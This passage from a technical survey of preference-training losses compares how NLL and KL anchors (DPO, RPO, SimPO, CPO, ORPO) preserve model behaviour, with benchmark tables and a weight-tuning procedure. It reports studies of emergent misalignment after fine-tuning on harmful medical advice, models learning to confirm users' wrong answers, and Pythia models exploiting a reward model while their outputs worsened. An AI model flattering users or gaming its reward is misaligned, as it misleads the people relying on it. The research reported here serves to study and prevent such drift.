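The guarantee depends on a coverage assumption about the target policy, which can be any policy that the trained model should match. A candidate reward may be wrong about the comparison between the target policy and the baseline. The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio, over all candidate rewards, of this error to the same reward's typical error on the pairs in the dataset. C is infinite if some reward can fit every pair and still be wrong about this comparison. When the baseline is the chosen responses, it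 is enough for them to cover the target policy's responses, so the data need not cover bad responses.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, trained language models against a reward model and compared its judgments with those of a stronger one. The judgments matched on 75.9% of comparisons when the reward model's training data supported every token of the response, and on 58.1% otherwise. An ordinary KL penalty does not distinguish between these cases.

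If the coverage assumption holds and the true reward is among the candidates, RPO's average true reward falls short of the target policy's by at most an amount proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of pairs. The bound grows with C², with the target policy's KL divergence from the reference, and with (1 + e^R)², where R is the range of the rewards. Because that last factor is about 14 for R = 1 and about 22,000 for R = 5, the theorem's reasoning is more useful than the numerical bound it gives.

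The theorem bounds only reward, so a policy could change its answers completely and still satisfy the bound. It also applies to the exact optimum, on prompts like those in training. For a new set of prompts, the bound is multiplied by the largest ratio of a prompt's frequency in the new set to its frequency in training. This ratio is infinite if the new set includes prompts that the training distribution never produces. Liu and colleagues argue that the ratio is moderate for two chat benchmarks because the prompts overlap in a two-dimensional plot of their 1,536-dimensional embeddings. This is weak evidence, since different prompts can land close together in two dimensions.

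Liu and colleagues tested RPO on the training recipes of two open chat models, Zephyr-7B-beta and Zephyr-7B-gemma, using the chosen responses as anchor text. After training, these responses were clearly more likely under RPO than under DPO. The table compares each model before preference training with its DPO and RPO versions. The last three rows come from a variant that averages the NLL over tokens. MT-Bench is a set of two-turn conversations scored by GPT-4, and MBPP tests short Python programs.

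| Model | Test | Before | DPO | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-beta | MT-Bench, out of 10 | 5.09 | 7.28 | 7.38 |
| Zephyr-beta | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | 7.2% | 21.2% | 23.3% |
| Zephyr-gemma | MT-Bench, out of 10 | 7.27 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| Zephyr-gemma | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | 8.4% | 15.4% | 15.5% |
| Zephyr-gemma | GSM8K | 45.4% | 45.3% | 49.9% |
| Zephyr-gemma | ARC-Easy | 75.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |
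| Zephyr-gemma | MBPP | 50.3% | 54.2% | 54.2% |

RPO matched or beat DPO on every test in the table, though its lead was often small. When GPT-4 compared the two directly, RPO won 56% of the time for the first model and 54% for the second, but with 150 comparisons each, neither figure is clearly different from 50%. The experiments are weak evidence about preservation, because DPO alone had not noticeably lowered any of these scores, so the anchor had almost no damage to prevent.

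### InstructGPT's pretraining mix

InstructGPT is an early test of general data in a case where training had damaged the model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations and then trained it on customer prompts with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. To recover the benchmark scores that PPO had lowered, OpenAI added the NLL of random text from GPT-3's pretraining data to the loss, with a weight of 27.8.

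The table gives scores for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, when the prompt contained a few solved examples. The first three tasks test reading comprehension, and HellaSwag tests common sense.

| Task | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO + pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| QuAC | 45.4 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
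| French–English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The mix eliminated the regressions on three tasks and most of the regression on the other two, while the labellers' preference for the model's answers hardly changed. It recovered less when the prompt contained no solved examples. In that setting, the anchored model scored 59.9 on SQuADv2 and 15.2 on DROP, compared with 64.3 and 27.5 for GPT-3. A model fine-tuned only on demonstrations scored 15.8 on DROP, so much of the loss on DROP probably came from supervised training rather than PPO.

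The researchers computed the anchor on eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement learning episode, which doubled the training time. With only four, the loss on pretraining text often rose throughout training.

Pretraining text also pulls a model towards GPT-3 as it was before any fine-tuning, including its faults. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 answered truthfully 31% of the time. PPO raised this to 55%, but PPO with the pretraining mix scored 30%. The largest model kept most of its gain, with 28% for GPT-3, 76% for PPO and 71% for PPO with the mix. When the prompt also told that model to answer only if it was certain, the figures were 44%, 94% and 61%, so the mix removed about two thirds of the improvement.

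The researchers also tried a simpler solution, increasing the KL penalty. On the smallest model, they raised its coefficient from 0.02 to 2 without the pretraining mix. Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. With the mix, a weight of 20 or more restored the scores on both benchmarks, and some of these weights reduced the reward only slightly.

The comparison mainly suggests that an anchor has to cover the kind of text where the damage occurs. The KL penalty was computed on the model's responses to customers' prompts, which were mostly requests for writing, brainstorming and open-ended answers. The NLL term was computed on pretraining text, which is much broader. Because the two terms used different text, the comparison does not show that NLL is generally better than a KL penalty.

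General data can even help with the task being trained. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained models with 150 million parameters on web text and then on a small amount of mathematics, code or instruction data. Mixing web text into the second stage lowered the loss on the new task as much as having up to 1.87 times the task data would have. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to navigate websites, and adding ordinary instruction data improved its accuracy by up to 4.5%. They did not measure whether the models kept their old abilities. Replay also lengthens training, which takes twice as many steps if half of them use general data.

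### Replaying the model's own outputs

Most developers who start from an open-weight model do not have its pretraining data, but they can sample text from the model. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested whether such samples can replace the original data. They pretrained a model with 205 million parameters on educational web pages and fine-tuned it on mathematical text. A KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting of the web pages, whether they computed it on real pretraining text or on the model's own samples. Using an NLL term instead of the KL penalty worked slightly less well.

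On the model's own samples, the NLL and KL penalties have the same gradient on average. The NLL gradient is noisier because it treats each sampled token as the only correct answer, while the KL penalty uses the reference's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Marek and colleagues attribute the difference to this noise, which matters most when batches are small. The noise probably also explains why InstructGPT needed so many pretraining examples.

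In their most practical experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. To obtain anchor text, they gave the original model only the marker that opens a document. Although it was a chat model, it generated text resembling its pretraining data, such as scientific abstracts, essays and Python code. Llama's pretraining data is unpublished, so they also tried substituting the training data of another model, Olmo 3.

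The KL penalty almost completely prevented declines on three benchmarks of science and general knowledge, with either kind of text. NLL on the Olmo 3 data caused more forgetting than fine-tuning with no anchor. Marek and colleagues suggest that this training forced the model to learn a new distribution, as expected from the identity when q differs from π_ref. General data is therefore risky for an NLL anchor unless it closely resembles what the model was trained on.

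These results are limited evidence about DPO. The main loss was ordinary next-token prediction, the Llama benchmarks tested knowledge rather than dispositions, and most of the other experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters. Samples that look like web documents may do little to preserve how a model refuses requests or handles disagreement, because these behaviours appear in conversations.

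A model also needs spare capacity to learn without forgetting. Marek and colleagues trained models with 6 million parameters on English and Spanish text, and then on Spanish alone. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish without losing English. One pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish only by losing some English, and the strength of the KL penalty only determined the balance between the two.

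*Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a recipe that also covers conversations. The developers fine-tuned Nemotron 3 Super, an open model whose post-training data is public. They mixed the new task data with a sample of that original data and with chat responses and reasoning traces that the unmodified model had generated. A developer without access to the original data could still generate the responses and traces, given suitable prompts.

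Another option is to make the training data resemble the model's behaviour. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) attributes reinforcement learning's lower forgetting, compared with SFT, to its use of on-policy responses rather than to the KL penalty, and suggests that approximately on-policy data may be enough to reduce forgetting. For a preference dataset, this favours pairs that a recent version of the model wrote. An anchor on the chosen responses then stays close to what the model already did, as in the case with the log 2 limit, though it still covers only the prompts in the dataset.

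### Protecting alignment with a few examples

Developers often know which disposition they want to keep but have only a few examples of it. In 2025, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, tested seven ways of using such examples during supervised fine-tuning:

- mixing them into the training data, with normal or increased weight
- a KL penalty towards the original model on the examples
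- a penalty on changes in the model's internal representations of them
- removing the part of each task gradient that lies along the examples' gradient
- DPO on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers
- Safe LoRA and O-LoRA, two methods that restrict the weight updates

The first experiment fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice. Such narrow training can also make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The anchor text was about 300 helpful, honest and harmless answers, intended to confine the bad advice to medical questions.

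For each method, Azarbal and colleagues plotted the share of medical answers that were harmful, which was the intended result of training, against the share of general answers that remained aligned. Methods that protected the general answers better usually taught the medical behaviour less well. The KL penalty and DPO gave the best combinations of the two. Simply mixing in the examples slightly reduced general alignment, and giving them more weight improved it but made the model learn the medical task less well.

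The gap between mixing and the KL penalty probably has the same cause as the Olmo 3 result. The original model had not written the example answers, so NLL taught the model a new dataset's style, while the KL penalty kept the model's predictions on the same text close to the original's. Azarbal and colleagues offer this explanation but had not repeated the experiment with answers sampled from the model. They also note that some of the preferred answers were not especially well aligned, only better than the alternatives.

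The second experiment used a small Gemma model trained on greatest-common-divisor problems. In some problems, the user proposed a correct answer and the assistant confirmed it. The model became better at mathematics but also began to confirm wrong answers. The anchor text showed an assistant correcting false claims about capital cities. Removing the conflicting part of the gradient gave the best trade-off, and the KL penalty also looked promising, but results varied widely across six training runs.

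The examples mainly protected behaviour on related subjects. Only corrections of greatest-common-divisor answers stopped the model from agreeing with wrong answers to greatest-common-divisor problems.

In a toy experiment, Azarbal and colleagues taught a model to choose a colour based on a point and a trigger word, then reversed the colours when the trigger word named a positive emotion. Accuracy on every other category of words fell to zero. Adding one word from another category usually restored accuracy on little beyond that word, while adding five often protected the rest of their category and some others. Accuracy on words for negative emotions recovered most slowly, and adding those words rarely helped other categories. Behaviour close to the intended change may therefore need the most anchor text.

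Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, ran a similar comparison but computed the KL penalty on the fine-tuning data. The penalty prevented emergent misalignment, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour and interfered with a harmless arithmetic task. The contrast with Azarbal and colleagues' results suggests that a KL penalty works better on separate text, where it does not directly oppose what the developer is trying to teach.

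Kaczér and colleagues also mixed in random examples from a general instruction dataset. The model learned its tasks well, but the examples only partly prevented misalignment and made more answers incoherent. Choosing the examples more carefully gave the best overall results. For each candidate answer, they computed

score = (NLL under misaligned models − NLL under the aligned model) / NLL under the aligned model

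where the NLL is an average per token and a small constant in the denominator prevents extreme values. An answer with an NLL of 1.0 under the aligned model and 1.5 under the misaligned ones scores 0.5. High-scoring answers are those that misalignment makes much less likely, so training on them opposes that change directly. Many of the top answers were refusals, which made the model's other answers less coherent, so Kaczér and colleagues filtered refusals out.

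To compute the score, a developer needs models that already show the unwanted change. Kaczér and colleagues had several, none of them trained on the dataset they were defending against. A developer can therefore use the method without knowing which data will cause the problem, but does need to know what kind of drift to expect. Examples selected to counter broadly harmful answers may do nothing to stop a model from becoming more sycophantic.

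## Setting the weight of the anchor

Published weights for the anchor range from 0.03 to more than 1. Much of this spread comes from differences in how the code computes the NLL, how long the responses are, and how strong the preference push w is.

### Summed and averaged NLL

Averaging the negative log-likelihood over tokens, rather than summing it, divides the anchor's strength by the response length. The anchor can then be too weak to stop the likelihood of a chosen response from falling.

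At the start of DPO training with β = 0.1, a pair has zero margin and w is 0.05. If g+ · g− is 1.4 times ‖g+‖², DPO alone would make the chosen response less likely. By the threshold formula given earlier, λ must exceed 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 on a summed NLL to prevent this. For a 200-token response, a coefficient of 1 on an averaged NLL is equivalent to 0.005 on a summed one, a quarter of the required weight.

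If the gradients keep the same proportions, this anchor becomes strong enough to stop the chosen response from losing likelihood once w has fallen to 0.0125, at a margin of about 19.5. Until then, the anchor only slows the decline.

The same factor makes the anchor weaker on long responses than on short ones. A coefficient of 1 gives an effective weight of 0.05 on a 20-token response and 0.0005 on a 2,000-token response. (If the code averages over all the tokens in a batch instead, every response gets the weight that a response of average length would get.) Recent models write very long responses, and the DPO setup in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) uses sequences of up to 64K tokens, with summed log-probabilities and β = 0.5. In that setup, an averaged anchor with a coefficient of 1 would have an effective weight of 0.00005 on a 20,000-token response, against a starting w of 0.25. Averaging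 the log-likelihoods inside the preference loss as well avoids this problem, because the preference loss and the anchor then push on the chosen response with weights that shrink at the same rate as it gets longer.

A paper's formula doesn't always show whether the code sums the negative log-likelihood (NLL) over tokens or averages it. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* writes its anchor as −log π(y+|x), with no division by length, but adds that at λ = 0.5 the term was about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training. The DPO loss starts at 0.693, so the NLL must have been about 1.4. The code probably averages, because 1.4 is a plausible NLL per token, whereas a sum over 200 such tokens would be 280.

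### Runs with and without an anchor

Many later recipes follow Pang and colleagues, whose mathematics experiment was described at the start. They tried weights of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 on an averaged NLL, settled on 1, and used it for all three of their datasets. The table shows test accuracy after one round of training. ARC-Challenge contains multiple-choice science questions, and MATH contains competition mathematics problems.

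| Test | Before | DPO | DPO + NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.6% | 61.8% | 73.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8% | 82.8% | 84.8% |
| MATH | 12.5% | 12.4% | 17.7% |

Fine-tuning the model on the chosen solutions before DPO did not replace the anchor. This approach scored 60.3% on GSM8K, compared with 73.1% with the anchor, and 10.5% on MATH. The model had written nearly all the solutions itself, so it gave them fairly high probability from the start. Pang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the anchor is necessary for text from other sources.

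Meta used a smaller coefficient, 0.2, for the models in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It added the anchor to keep responses in the desired format and to prevent the chosen responses from losing likelihood. Meta also removed special formatting tokens, such as the one that ends a response, from the DPO loss after seeing models repeat their endings or stop abruptly. These tokens occur in both the chosen and rejected responses, so the loss raises and lowers their likelihood at once. Developers whose models show the same symptoms could try removing these tokens from the loss before raising λ. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), which describes an 8-billion-parameter model for judging other models' answers, compared only coefficients of 0.5 and 1 and chose 1.

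Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) report the most dramatic failures without an anchor in *GroupDPO*. They studied losses that compare several good responses with several bad ones. For each prompt, they collected responses from a pool of 16 models, ranked them with a reward model, and trained on the eight best and the eight worst. They also trained ordinary DPO on one random pair per prompt. All these losses average log-likelihoods over tokens in both the preference term and the anchor.

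The table shows the average score of Gemma 3 4B on 13 benchmarks after one epoch with β = 2. The "Margin" loss compares the average log-ratio of the good responses with that of the bad ones. Before preference training, the model scored 27.9.

| Loss | λ = 0 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on one pair per prompt | 24.1 | 31.3 |
| Margin | 8.6 | 29.7 |

Without the anchor, both losses made the model worse. The Margin run scored 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and 2.7% on a programming test, so the model had practically stopped giving usable answers. On OLMo 3 7B, Leng and colleagues found that the likelihood of the good responses relative to the reference model fell substantially under all four group losses they tested, and that the anchor prevented most of the fall.

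The anchor made less difference when the model wrote its own training responses. Qwen3-4B trained on its own solutions to mathematics problems, and the anchor raised its average on six mathematics tests by between 0.7 and 3.2 points, depending on the loss. These scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so they don't reflect the later collapse of some unanchored runs that had improved at first.

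Leng and colleagues compared only λ = 0 and λ = 1, so they did not look for the best weight. In their experiments with DPO on Gemma, raising β from 2 to 10 increased the final average from 31.3 to 32.8. This change initially makes the preference push five times stronger, and so the anchor five times weaker by comparison. A much lighter anchor would therefore probably have worked at least as well, although β also affects how quickly the preference push fades.

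The sweep in *Mitigating Mismatch* found only a small benefit. The researchers trained a Llama-3-8B model on UltraFeedback with weights of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.03 gave the best results. That weight raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 24.3% to 26.1% and left the uncorrected rate at 21.9%. The share of held-out pairs in which the model's own likelihood was higher for the chosen response rose from 55.9% to 56.3%. The paper's own loss, HyPO, did better on all three measures. Because the researchers picked the weight by its AlpacaEval score, the 1.8-point gain may be overstated.

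### Why recommended weights differ

An update depends on the ratio of λ to w, with both expressed for a summed NLL. This is especially true with popular optimizers such as AdamW, which largely cancel the overall size of the gradient. The table converts the published weights for a 200-token response at the start of training. It assumes an averaged NLL for both Llama 3 and *Mitigating Mismatch*, with β = 0.1 for Llama 3 and β = 0.01 for *Mitigating Mismatch*, the value in that paper's matching DPO run.

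| Recipe | Published weight | λ on a summed NLL | Starting w | λ/w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 1 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Leng and colleagues, β = 2 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 1 |
| Leng and colleagues, β = 10 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.2 |
| *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* | 0.03 | 0.00015 | 0.005 | 0.03 |

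After conversion, two recipes with a coefficient of 1 can differ tenfold in strength, while coefficients of 0.2 and 0.03 turn out to be close in strength. If *Mitigating Mismatch* in fact summed the NLL, its ratio would be 6 instead of 0.03.

The anchor's relative strength depends on how fast w falls as well as on the starting ratio, and w falls more slowly when β is low. For 200-token responses, an averaged loss with β = 2 behaves like a summed loss with β = 0.01, so the margin has to reach 100 before w falls to 54% of its starting value. At β = 0.1, a margin of 10 is enough. With a low β, a developer can't count on the anchor gaining much relative strength during the run.

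Some of the remaining variation comes from the starting model. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) tested an anchor on two versions of Gemma-1.1-7B, which solved mathematics problems using a Python interpreter. The first had gone through three epochs of SFT on such problems. After three rounds of DPO, it scored 83.9% on GSM8K without the anchor and 81.7% with it. The second had received only 100 steps of SFT. After a single round of DPO, it scored 57.8% without the anchor and 61.0% with it. The anchor also hurt the first model and helped the second on MATH.

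The paper concludes that an anchor helps when the starting model has not yet learned the task well. This is plausible, since the anchor adds more SFT. But the two comparisons also differ in the number of rounds, which may be the more important factor, because Pang and colleagues saw a large benefit even after SFT on the chosen solutions. In the third round, the anchored model gave the chosen responses a higher log-likelihood than the unanchored one (−126 against −166) but solved fewer problems. The paper suggests that the anchor concentrated the model on too few kinds of solution, which matters more when each round trains on samples from the previous one.

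The learning rate and the source of the responses also matter. In the same project, plain DPO with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ ruined the model's reasoning within a few steps. With on-policy responses and a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ or 4 × 10⁻⁷, DPO improved the model. Leng and colleagues used 10⁻⁶ and responses mostly from other models, which may be why their runs depended so heavily on the anchor. A lower learning rate may therefore reduce the need for a large λ.

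### The cost of too much weight

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, measured the trade-off between the likelihood of the chosen response and the margin. Their loss multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a factor f between 0 and 1:

L = −log σ(β × log[π(y+|x)/π_ref(y+|x)] − f × β × log[π(y−|x)/π_ref(y−|x)])

Like Flex-DPO, this loss contains an implicit anchor. The anchor's weight is (1/f − 1) × w, where w is the push on the rejected response.

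For a small step, lowering f changes the chosen log-likelihood in proportion to (1 − f) × g+ · g−, and the margin in proportion to (1 − f) × (g+ · g− − ‖g−‖²). Yang and colleagues computed both quantities for Llama 3 8B on the UltraFeedback test set and found the first positive for 71.4% of pairs and the second negative for 81.7%. On most pairs, lowering f therefore raises the likelihood of the chosen response but reduces the margin.

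They then trained two models on UltraFeedback with many values of f. The table shows their MT-Bench scores out of 10, as judged by GPT-4o. Before preference training, Llama scored 5.64 and Qwen 5.88.

| f | Equivalent anchor | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 0 | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 × w | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 × w | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 × w | 6.73 | 6.87 |
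| 0.7 | 0.43 × w | 6.50 | 6.58 |
| 0.5 | 1 × w | 6.12 | 6.15 |

Small anchors made little difference to quality, and some of the variation is probably noise. The decline at the bottom of the table is clearer. At f = 0.5, Llama kept only about half of its improvement from DPO, and Qwen about a quarter. Leng and colleagues got good results with a starting ratio of 1, so this value isn't excessive for every dataset.

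Setting f = 0.95 changed likelihood far more than quality. The average NLL of held-out chosen responses was 1.5 per token, compared with 2.9 under DPO. A developer tracking only NLL would see a large improvement, but neither model scored higher on MT-Bench. With f = 1.05, which acts like a slightly negative anchor, Llama soon produced unreadable text.

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss in *Understanding Likelihood Over-Optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using six settings of each loss, and used a reward model to compare the answers to 433 prompts with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The best checkpoints tended to have intermediate likelihoods for the chosen responses. Pushing the likelihood higher often made the answers worse, an effect they call likelihood over-optimization.

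One study added an NLL term to DPO and tested four weights for it at each of three values of β. The quality of the answers hardly changed when the term had little effect on the likelihood of the chosen responses, and it did not always improve when the term raised that likelihood.

The best likelihood also depends on the behaviour the developer wants to keep. Across the training runs, models with higher likelihoods answered more factual questions correctly, while models with lower likelihoods wrote more varied text. Developers who care mainly about factual recall may therefore prefer a heavier anchor than those who care about open-ended writing. But this is a correlation and does not establish that raising λ improves recall.

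Work from 2026 supports a middle range of anchor weights. In the unanchored runs by Leng and colleagues, the model deteriorated badly when the likelihood of the chosen responses fell too far. Im and colleagues saw the opposite failure in their anchored Llama model, which kept its benchmark scores but got much worse at open-ended answers.

A very heavy anchor can itself cause drift. Leng and colleagues also trained three models on the good responses alone, which is what an anchored loss becomes when λ is extremely large. Average scores rose for all three, but scores on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, fell from 62.5% to 58.4% for Gemma 3 4B, from 80.6% to 73.4% for OLMo 3 7B, and from 87.6% to 83.0% for OLMo 3.1 32B. Under DPO with λ = 1, the first two models improved and the third stayed about the same.

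### A tuning procedure

The experiments suggest the following procedure. Its numbers come from a small number of setups and are only starting points.

1. Find out whether the code sums or averages the NLL, and compute λ/w for a response of typical length.
2. Train once with λ = 0 and once on the anchor text alone. These runs show what each term does by itself. If the run with λ = 0 does no damage, there may be no reason to add an anchor.
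3. Try starting ratios of about 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. For DPO with β = 0.1 and 200-token responses, these correspond to coefficients of 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 on an averaged NLL.
4. Compare the runs on the quality of sampled answers and on at least one measure of off-target behaviour, and keep the smallest weight beyond which neither improves.

The most useful curves to watch during each run are the log-likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses relative to the reference model, on both training and held-out pairs. Training libraries often multiply these by β and plot them as "rewards", which makes runs with different β hard to compare. In *DPOConfig*, a Hugging Face forum discussion, Kathi describes a case where β affected the plot but not the training. Kathi trained with only the SFT loss and saw higher chosen rewards at higher β, although the models' outputs did not differ.

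The chosen likelihood often falls moderately in good runs, so a fall alone does not show that λ is too small. Shi and colleagues recommend two additional signals, both based on the model's ten most likely next tokens. One is their total probability. When it declines, the model picks unlikely tokens more often and may, for example, switch languages mid-answer.

The other signal is the entropy of the ten probabilities. Suppose only two tokens matter and the preferred one's probability falls from 80% to 50% and then to 20%. The entropy rises from 0.72 to 1 bit, then returns to 0.72. It rises as the model spreads probability more evenly across the tokens, which Shi and colleagues associate with better answers. The later fall begins once an alternative has overtaken the preferred token. In their DPO and IPO runs, answer quality often began to decline at about the same point. If the entropy starts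 to fall while the chosen likelihood is still falling, the developer should stop earlier, lower the learning rate or raise λ.

When the anchor has too much weight, the rejected responses gain likelihood along with the chosen ones, the margin stops growing early, and accuracy on held-out pairs drops. If the likelihood of the chosen responses keeps rising on training pairs but not on held-out ones, the model is memorizing the anchor text. Another sign of too much weight is that the model's answers increasingly resemble those of a model trained on the anchor alone.

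None of these curves measures off-target behaviour, so the final choice of weight needs a separate test. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) used such a test to set the weight of a KL penalty rather than an NLL anchor. For each of four models, the researchers chose a weight that kept F1 scores and perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, at their pretrained levels. The same approach works for λ if the test covers the behaviour the developer wants to preserve. If a heavier anchor raises the chosen likelihood but off-target behaviour keeps drifting, the developer should stop increasing λ and choose different anchor text.

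## Deciding whether to keep the reference model

Several newer preference losses omit DPO's reference model. Omitting it saves computation and, according to critics of the reference model, brings training closer to the way a model generates text. It also removes the only part of the loss that depends on how the model behaved before training. A developer who wants to preserve that behaviour therefore needs to know what, if anything, replaces the reference model.

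### Three losses without a reference

SimPO, by Meng and colleagues, scores each response by its average log-likelihood per token:

L_SimPO = −log σ(β × [log π(y+|x)/|y+| − log π(y−|x)/|y−|] − γ)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in a response and γ is a target margin. Meng and colleagues recommend β between 2 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5. At β = 2.5 and γ = 1, the chosen response's average log-probability per token must exceed the rejected response's by 0.4 before the loss drops to 0.693, the value at which DPO starts. On a Mistral-7B model fine-tuned on chat data, SimPO reached a length-corrected win rate of 21.5% on AlpacaEval 2. Removing the target margin lowered the rate to 16.8%. Removing length normalization instead lowered it to 11.9% and led to long, repetitive answers.

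Neither addition keeps the chosen response likely. If both averages fall by the same amount, the loss stays the same, and a larger γ tended to lower the likelihood of the chosen responses.

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, deal with this by adding a supervised term. Their loss, CPO, sums log-likelihoods over tokens:

L_CPO = −log σ(β × [log π(y+|x) − log π(y−|x)]) + NLL(y+)

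The first term is the DPO loss with a uniform reference, which gives every response the same probability and so cancels out. Xu and colleagues prove that, up to a constant, this term is an upper bound on the DPO loss whose reference is the ideal policy behind the chosen responses. They add the NLL term to keep the trained policy close to that ideal policy. Both arguments are about staying close to the chosen responses, and neither gives a reason to expect the policy to stay close to the model it started from.

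Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, combine SFT and preference training in a single stage. They take the geometric mean P of a response's token probabilities and compare the odds P/(1 − P) of the two responses:

L_ORPO = −log σ(log odds(y+) − log odds(y−)) + λ × NLL(y+)

The NLL is averaged over tokens. Hong and colleagues weight the odds-ratio term instead of the NLL, and their weights of 0.1 to 0.25 are equivalent to a λ of 4 to 10 on the NLL. At these settings, ORPO is mostly SFT with a mild penalty on the rejected response.

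Like DPO's loss, the odds term alone doesn't determine how likely the chosen response is. It equals 0.51 when P is 0.5 for the chosen response and 0.4 for the rejected one, and also when P is 0.010 and 0.0067. Only the NLL term distinguishes the two cases. In a run with a 350-million-parameter model and equal weights on both terms, chosen responses became about as likely as under plain SFT, while rejected ones became less likely.

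### Removing the reference and adding an anchor

CPO and ORPO remove DPO's reference model and add a likelihood anchor. A developer can make either change without the other.

| | No anchor | Anchor on the chosen response |
|---|---|---|
| With a reference | DPO | DPO + NLL |
| Without a reference | SimPO | CPO, ORPO, SLiC-HF |

*RainbowPO* (2024), which breaks preference losses into components, also lists the missing reference and the SFT term as separate features of ORPO. Results are easy to misread when both change at once. In the translation experiments by Xu and colleagues, a 13-billion-parameter model had an average quality score of 82.7 on translations from English. DPO lowered the score to 82.1, and CPO raised it to 85.7. The missing reference alone doesn't explain this difference, because CPO did worse without its NLL term and DPO improved significantly when the term was added.

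### The case against the reference

DPO trains a margin relative to the reference model, so its loss on a pair can be low while the rejected response is still more likely than the chosen one. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* calls this premature satisfaction and gives an example with β = 1. The reference gives the chosen response a log-likelihood 3 lower than that of the rejected one, and training has reduced the gap to 1. The relative margin is then 2, and the update strength has fallen to 0.12, whereas a loss without the reference would still apply a strength of 0.73.

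After DPO training on UltraFeedback, Meng and colleagues found that in almost half of the pairs with a positive relative margin, the rejected response still had the higher average likelihood. Critics of the reference model consider this a mismatch between training and use, because a model generates text from its own probabilities without using a reference.

The mismatch is real, but its importance is doubtful. When a model answers a prompt, it doesn't choose between the two recorded responses, and it will almost never produce either word for word. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained 17 Llama-2 models on UltraFeedback with various losses. Models that ordered more held-out pairs correctly by likelihood tended to give answers that a public reward model scored above the base model's less often, with a rank correlation of −0.78.

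A more straightforward argument for dropping the reference model is that training takes less time and memory without it. In tests by Meng and colleagues, SimPO, which has no reference model, ran about 20% faster than an ordinary DPO implementation and used about 10% less memory. A developer who keeps the reference model can avoid the extra memory by computing its log-likelihoods once, before training starts.

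### What the reference contributes

With a reference model, every pair starts with a margin of zero and the same update strength, whatever the length of its responses. Without one, the starting strength depends on the responses. For example, if a chosen response has 200 tokens, a rejected one has 100, and each token has a log-likelihood of −1, CPO's preference term starts at nearly full strength at β = 0.1. If the lengths are swapped, it starts close to zero. This difference favours longer answers, and in Meng and colleagues' experiments, CPO models wrote answers about 50% longer than SimPO models did.

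SimPO's length normalization removes most of this dependence, and its target margin, γ, partly replaces the reference. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, describe γ as a fixed substitute for the margin that the reference sets separately for each pair. They derive the rest of the loss from a reinforcement learning objective that rewards varied output (high entropy), whereas DPO's objective penalizes distance from a reference. They present length normalization and the target margin, which do not follow from this derivation, as practical additions.

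They then tested this objective with online training, in which a model learns from a reward model's scores of its own new samples. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, Pythia models of all three sizes overoptimized, exploiting the reward model while their summaries got worse, but training with a KL penalty towards the reference remained stable. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized even at 5 × 10⁻⁸ and never beat its SFT starting point. The entropy term wasn't the reason some runs were stable, because the smallest model did about as well without it.

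These were mostly single runs. SimPO trains on a fixed dataset, which may help keep it stable. Meng and colleagues measured a fairly small KL divergence from the starting model after SimPO training, and they attribute this to a low learning rate, varied data and the robustness of pretrained models. They also warn that, without a reference, a model could in principle reach a low loss while its output degenerates. A developer who repeatedly collects new pairs from the model is closer to the online case and has more reason to keep the reference.

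DPO uses the reference model only on the responses in the dataset, so it protects the model's prior behaviour less than the theory suggests. Removing it lifts a restraint on how far each pair's margin moves, but the reference never directly restrained behaviour on other prompts.

### Using the reference only when it agrees with the judge

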